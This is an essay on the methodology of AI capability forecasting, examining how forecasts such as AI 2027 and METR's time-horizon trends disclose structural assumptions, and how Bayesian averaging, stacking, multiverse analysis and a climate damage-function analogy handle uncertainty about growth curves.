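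### How much forecasters disclose

A forecaster's choice of equation can be:

- *unstated*, if readers could learn about it only from the code or by working it out themselves
- *stated but fixed*, if the forecaster describes it but uses it in every run
- *varied*, if the forecaster runs alternatives and reports the results.

Most of the fixed choices in the audit are stated, including Whitfill and Wu's ratio of research to training compute and the exact human times in the Bayesian reanalysis. Tadepalli also says his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement and is unsuitable for studying fully automated research.

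AI 2027 has the clearest unstated choice. The forecasters assumed that AI would speed up software progress more and more on the way to a superhuman coder. The write-up described this as an exponential rise from the starting rate to the final one. Suppose the speed-up is 1.1-fold today and 8.5-fold at the end. Halfway there, the code gave

1.1 · (8.5/1.1)^0.5 = 3.06

The forecasters had meant the exponential to apply only to the part above 1, which gives

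1 + 0.1 · (7.5/0.1)^0.5 = 1.87

Both curves start and end at the same points, and either could fairly be called "exponential". Correcting this bug moved the median nine months later. The forecasters added the intended formula to the write-up in December 2025, eight months after publication.

This case doesn't quite fit the definition of a hidden subjective input, because the forecasters didn't choose the code's version by judgement. The fixed d comes closer, but the write-up stated its value, and letting it vary barely changed the median.

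The audit of these eight forecasts supports the criticism that forecasters often tell readers about a structural choice, sometimes very frankly, and then publish an interval or percentage that leaves it out. Tadepalli, for example, says that experiments might be a bottleneck, but readers can't tell from his 49% how much difference that would make. Calling such choices "hidden" is usually too strong, at least for someone who reads the forecasts in full.

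### Explicit models and headline dates

Readers can see the assumptions in a model, even a flawed one, but not those behind an unaided guess. If an expert simply says that AI will automate coding in 2029, nobody can check whether she assumed exponential growth or made an arithmetic mistake. AI 2027's forecasters published their code, so titotal could find the bug, and Peter Johnson's criticisms prompted or inspired the May revisions. In his reply to titotal, Lifland gave this kind of scrutiny as one reason for publishing the model, and letting others build on it as another. thezvi adds that most claims about the future of AI would fail much faster under the same scrutiny.

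People also have to make decisions whether or not a good model exists. Someone who ignores every AI forecast when choosing a career is still relying on a forecast, perhaps that the next twenty years will resemble the last twenty, and that forecast has no error bars either.

These are good reasons to publish a model, but they don't show how much anyone should trust its output. A forecaster whose model has many adjustable parameters can unintentionally adjust them until the output agrees with what she already believed. Lifland said he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent. But he also said the modelling had changed his views and Kokotajlo's.

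The forecasters disclose in the write-up how much judgement went into their numbers. A logistic curve predicted that AI would master RE-Bench in 2026, but Lifland replaced this with a wider range, from September 2025 to January 2031. Jurkovic describes one of his figures for the difficulty of working without ready-made feedback as "mostly an intuitive guess".

titotal's complaint, which thezvi quotes, was partly about presentation. The scenario came with five research appendices and simulation code, which made it look rigorous, and a video about it had millions of views. Probably few of those viewers read a table of growth shapes in an appendix. That is a plausible guess, but no one seems to have measured what they took away from it.

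AI 2027's title was misleading on its own. At publication, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 once he allowed for factors outside the models, and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters who worked with them had a combined median of 2033. All of these dates were in the summary at the top of the timelines forecast, so readers who opened the document could find the disagreement without reading the technical details. The forecasters have since added a note to the summary that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had earlier hesitated to add a disclaimer, partly because he feared that some readers would then dismiss the model as useless.

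Public criticism also tends to come after a forecast has spread. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as support for his view that warnings about AI need traditional peer review. thezvi replied that titotal's critique was the peer review, and a better one than a journal would have provided. The critique may well have been more thorough, but titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and critiqued it only after it became so popular. A journal's reviewers would have read the forecast before millions of people heard its date.

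Forecasters can help more readers see their main assumption by putting it next to the main number. In their abstract, Kwa and colleagues make their prediction about month-long tasks conditional on the results generalising to real software work. Tadepalli's abstract gives the 49% and calls an explosion "plausible but uncertain", but doesn't mention that the model leaves out experimental compute.

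## Combining several structures in one forecast

A forecaster who can't choose between equations can use several. She can nest them in one general equation, average their forecasts, or publish the forecasts side by side. The two main ways to set the weights in an average are Bayesian model averaging and stacking.

### Nesting and Bayesian model averaging

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, prefer nesting models where it is practical. Nesting requires a general equation that includes the rival forms as special cases, and a prior distribution for the parameter that distinguishes them. In the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, for example, the power law nests the linear trend, because an exponent of 1 gives a straight line. The power law has no ceiling, so the S-curve had to stay a separate model. Yao and colleagues accept that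 nesting very different models can take a lot of work, and that averaging them is then simpler.

*Bayesian model averaging* multiplies each model's prior probability by how well the model fits, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

weight of model k = (prior of k · fit of k) / (sum of prior · fit over all models)

Here "fit" is the probability the model assigned in advance to the observed data, averaged over every parameter value its prior allowed. The method therefore requires a prior for each model and another for that model's parameters.

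Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, share Draper's objection to relying on a single model. In their examples, averaging improved predictions on new data, but sometimes only slightly. In a study of liver patients, 81% of those classed as high-risk by the averaged model died, compared with 75% of those classed as high-risk by a standard method of choosing one model. A discussant pointed out that the standard errors were 5 and 6 percentage points.

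A model's priors can affect its weight far more than its forecast. Suppose a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, and its prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Yao and colleagues note that widening this to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the estimate, since the prior is almost flat near zero either way. But the model then spreads its probability over many more wrong values, and its weight falls roughly 10-fold or 100-fold. A forecaster could therefore give a quadratic trend almost no weight by putting a very wide prior on how fast growth might accelerate.

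### Stacking

*Stacking* ignores the models' prior probabilities and chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate. It leaves out each observation in turn, refits every model to the rest, and finds the weights w that maximise

average over i of log(w₁ · p₁(yᵢ) + w₂ · p₂(yᵢ) + …)

where p₁(yᵢ) is the probability that model 1 gives to observation i without having seen it.

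Yao and colleagues show the difference between Bayesian averaging and stacking with data from a bell curve centred on 3.4. The eight candidate models are bell curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so all of them are wrong. If the observations average exactly 3.4, Bayesian averaging favours the model centred on 3 over the one centred on 4 by 4.5 to 1 after 15 observations and by 22,000 to 1 after 100. As data accumulate, it puts nearly all the weight on one wrong model. Stacking keeps a mixture of models, which is closer to the true curve.

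Stacking needs more data than most AI trends provide. Yao and colleagues found that its scores are unreliable when there are fewer than about five observations per parameter. If each frontier AI model counts as one observation, Kwa and colleagues had 12, which is enough for a straight line, with two parameters, but not for a quadratic, with three.

Leaving out one observation at a time is also too easy a test for a forecast, because a fit that omits an AI model from 2024 can still use models from 2023 and 2025. *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) recommends hiding everything after a certain date instead. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves did this, but it tested predictions only six months ahead. Curves that predict equally well at six months can still differ by years on when AI will reach a 125-year horizon.

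### Averaging the dates for a 125-year horizon

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives mean dates of July 2032 for the linear trend, June 2030 for the power law and December 2029 for the quadratic. With equal weights, the average is about the start of 2031. If the linear trend gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, the average is about May 2031.

The average is a poor summary because the forecasts form two groups. The linear trend gives almost no chance of a 125-year horizon before 2031, while the other two curves probably reach it by then. The combined forecast has one peak around early 2030 and another in mid-2032, and the start of 2031 is in the dip between them.

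Now suppose the forecaster gives 20% to the S-curve and divides the other 80% equally. The S-curve almost never reaches a 125-year horizon, so there is no longer a mean date. She can still give the probability of arrival by each year:

| By the end of | Three curves | With 20% on the S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 5% | 4% |
| 2030 | 51% | 41% |
| 2032 | 92% | 74% |
| 2034 | nearly 100% | 80% |

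These approximate figures assume that the wait from January 2026 has a lognormal distribution matched to each curve's published 95% interval, and that the S-curve never reaches the threshold. The median still exists but moves from about December 2030 to about September 2031. With more than half the weight on the S-curve, there would be no median either.

### Where the weights come from

When two curves fit nearly equally well, the weights under Bayesian averaging come almost entirely from the prior. Suppose the only candidates are the linear and quadratic trends, and the quadratic fits 1.5 times as well:

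| Prior on linear | Weight after the data | Average date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 14% | April 2030 |
| 50% | 40% | December 2030 |
| 80% | 73% | October 2031 |

The data move each average by only two or three months, while the choice of prior moves it by a year and a half.

Deciding whether two fits are nearly equal also takes some judgement. The reanalysis's best and worst curves differ by about 6 points, which the simplest score-based weights would turn into a ratio of e⁶, or about 400 to 1. With the older AI models included, the gap is about 3 points and the ratio is about 20 to 1, which still doesn't look nearly equal.

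The ratios are misleading because the scores are uncertain. Yao and colleagues recommend averaging the weights over the plausible range of scores, which makes them less extreme. If the gap of 6 had a standard error of 6, the better of two curves would get about 83% of the weight instead of 99.8%. The reanalysis is probably right that its data are not enough to choose between the curves, but a forecaster who put its scores straight into a weighting formula could have concluded that they were.

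### Showing every specification

A forecaster who doesn't trust any set of weights can publish all the results. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) pointed out that researchers can process the same raw data in many reasonable ways, each producing a different data set and perhaps a different result. A *multiverse analysis* reports all the results.

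Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed a similar method in *Specification Curve*. The researcher lists every specification that is justified in theory, statistically valid and not redundant, then plots the results together so readers can see which choices matter. Finally, the researcher tests all the specifications jointly.

The Bayesian reanalysis contains enough results for a small multiverse analysis. It gives dates for reaching a 125-year horizon under three trends and three definitions of success: a 50% success rate, an 80% rate on tasks of average difficulty ("typical"), and an 80% rate on tasks drawn at random ("marginal").

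| Trend | 50% success | 80%, typical | 80%, marginal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | July 2032 | December 2032 | August 2034 |
| Power law | June 2030 | September 2030 | September 2031 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | February 2030 | December 2030 |

Replacing the linear trend with the quadratic moves the date by 31 to 44 months. Replacing 50% success with the marginal version of 80% moves it by 12 to 25 months, which is more than the difference between the quadratic and the power law. A forecaster who is sure that growth is accelerating should therefore spend more time deciding what counts as success than choosing between those two curves.

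Such a table needs no weights, but it doesn't give a probability either. Six of the nine dates are before 2032 only because two of the three trends accelerate, so they don't imply a two-thirds chance of arrival by then.

### The list of models

All four methods depend on which models the forecaster includes. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* warns that researchers can still add or omit analysis paths selectively, and suggests asking a larger group of people to propose them. Short et al. (2026) note in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical justification. The same is true of the growth curves chosen for AI forecasts, including those in the reanalysis.

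Averaging related models can also count the same assumption several times. If the forecaster weights the linear, power-law and quadratic trends equally, two-thirds of the total weight goes to accelerating growth. If she first divides the weight equally between exponential and accelerating growth, the linear trend gets half. Her average dates of early 2031 and May 2031 differ only because of this choice of weights.

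Adding sigmoids would have a larger effect. With equal weights, the one curve with a ceiling among the reanalysis's four gets 25% of the weight. Including the single sigmoid and the product of sigmoids from Ge and colleagues would raise the total weight on curves with a ceiling to 50% without any new evidence. Yao and colleagues show that stacking avoids this problem when the extra model is an exact copy, because it can split the same total weight between the copies.

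No weighting method can recover a form that isn't on the list, but adding every possible form doesn't solve the problem. Draper showed this with a sequence of ten yes-or-no results. A completely general model has to give a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences, which takes 1,023 free parameters. Assuming that every result is independent and has the same chance of being yes leaves only one. Each new observation roughly doubles the number of free parameters in the general model, so there can never be enough data to estimate them all, and some structure always has to come from judgement.

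Judgement about structure is easier to criticise when the forecaster writes it down as a prior. Suppose one forecaster puts 80% on the linear trend and 20% on the quadratic, and another does the reverse. Under the same lognormal approximation, the linear trend gives a 2.5% chance of a one-month horizon before March 2028, and the quadratic gives about 80%. The first forecaster's overall probability is therefore 18%, and the second's is 65%.

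If AI reaches the one-month horizon by then, the second forecaster will have given that outcome more than three times as much probability as the first. The first should then reduce her weight on the linear trend from 80% to 11%. If AI doesn't reach it, the first forecaster will have done better, having given that outcome 82% against the second's 35%. One result is weak evidence about a forecaster's judgement, and both of them could be using the wrong list. But nobody could make this comparison if each had published only a favourite curve.

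### Damage functions in climate economics

Climate economists have had a similar dispute over *damage functions*, which estimate how much economic output a given amount of warming would destroy. William Nordhaus's DICE model uses a quadratic function. Martin Weitzman added a much steeper term:

output remaining = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

T is the warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times. Without the last term, the function is quadratic. The losses are:

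| Warming | Quadratic | With Weitzman's term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |

The two curves are almost identical at the temperatures modern economies have experienced, so we can't use past losses to tell them apart. Weitzman chose his extra term to represent a judgement that 6°C of warming would halve output. Robert Pindyck objected that neither theory nor data determines these functions, and that the models make our knowledge look much more precise than it is.

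In 2010 a US government working group combined three climate-economy models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. It gave the models equal weight but reported results separately for three discount rates, with central estimates ranging from about $5 to $35 a tonne. Readers could see how much the discount rate mattered, but the headline averages hid the differences between the models. None of the three had a damage function as steep as Weitzman's, so his curve had no weight in the average. Comparing the models made some of the judgements visible but couldn't show which damage function was right at 6°C.

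Nuclear engineers had earlier dealt with sparse data on disasters. *Uncertainty analysis comes to integrated assessment models for climate change…and conversely* (Cooke, 2012) describes how they developed structured ways to use expert judgement, largely because they felt a heavy burden to justify their risk estimates.

### When measurements could separate the AI curves

Data on AI progress arrive faster than data on extreme warming, so forecasters may be able to rule out some of the growth curves within a few years. They can do this only once the curves' predictions differ by more than the measurement error. METR's errors have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so if one curve predicts a horizon of 100 hours and another predicts 200, a measurement of 150 fits both. For a single measurement to separate them, the predictions need to differ by about a factor of four.

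A rough calculation shows when that would happen. Suppose the linear and quadratic trends agree in December 2025, the date of the last AI model in the reanalysis, and then pass through the reanalysis's mean dates for one-month and 125-year horizons. The quadratic horizon would then be twice the linear one around the end of 2026 and four times as long around September 2027.

Uncertainty about the parameters makes the test slower. For a one-month horizon, the linear trend's 95% interval starts in March 2028, and the quadratic's ends in October 2028. An arrival between those dates would be compatible with both trends, while an earlier one would count against the linear trend and a later one against the quadratic. For the 125-year horizon, the overlap runs from June 2031 to March 2032.

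The power law and the quadratic are much harder to distinguish, since their mean dates for a one-month horizon differ by only two months. This doesn't matter for most purposes, because both curves would support similar decisions.

METR can't run any of these tests with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, the longest of which takes people about 30 hours. Telling the curves apart requires tasks long enough that the best models fail them.

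Longer tasks could introduce a new source of error. Fithian warns that beyond 30 hours, tasks that take humans longer may not be steadily harder for AI. Suppose AI ability improves at a constant rate, but tasks of 50 hours and 200 hours are about equally hard for AI. Soon after the time horizon reached 50 hours, it would jump to 200. On METR's plot this would look like superexponential growth, although ability hadn't accelerated.

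Plotting ability directly is one way to check whether progress is accelerating. Fithian's method estimates each AI model's ability from which tasks it passes. The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, but changing them can't turn a straight line into a curve, so the plot can still show acceleration. On the existing data, the rescaled abilities almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's published time horizons.

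*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar approach to many benchmarks at once, so researchers can keep measuring ability after AI models saturate any one of them. Extending its trend in a straight line from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. Using either scale to forecast the date of a one-month horizon requires a way to convert ability into human time.

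Even with reliable human times, it isn't obvious what a month-long task should be. In its January note, METR points out that most month-long human projects involve working with other people, while all of its own tasks are self-contained. It adds that different reasonable ways of extending the tasks could produce quite different trends. Two research groups could therefore build good suites of month-long tasks and still disagree about whether growth is exponential.
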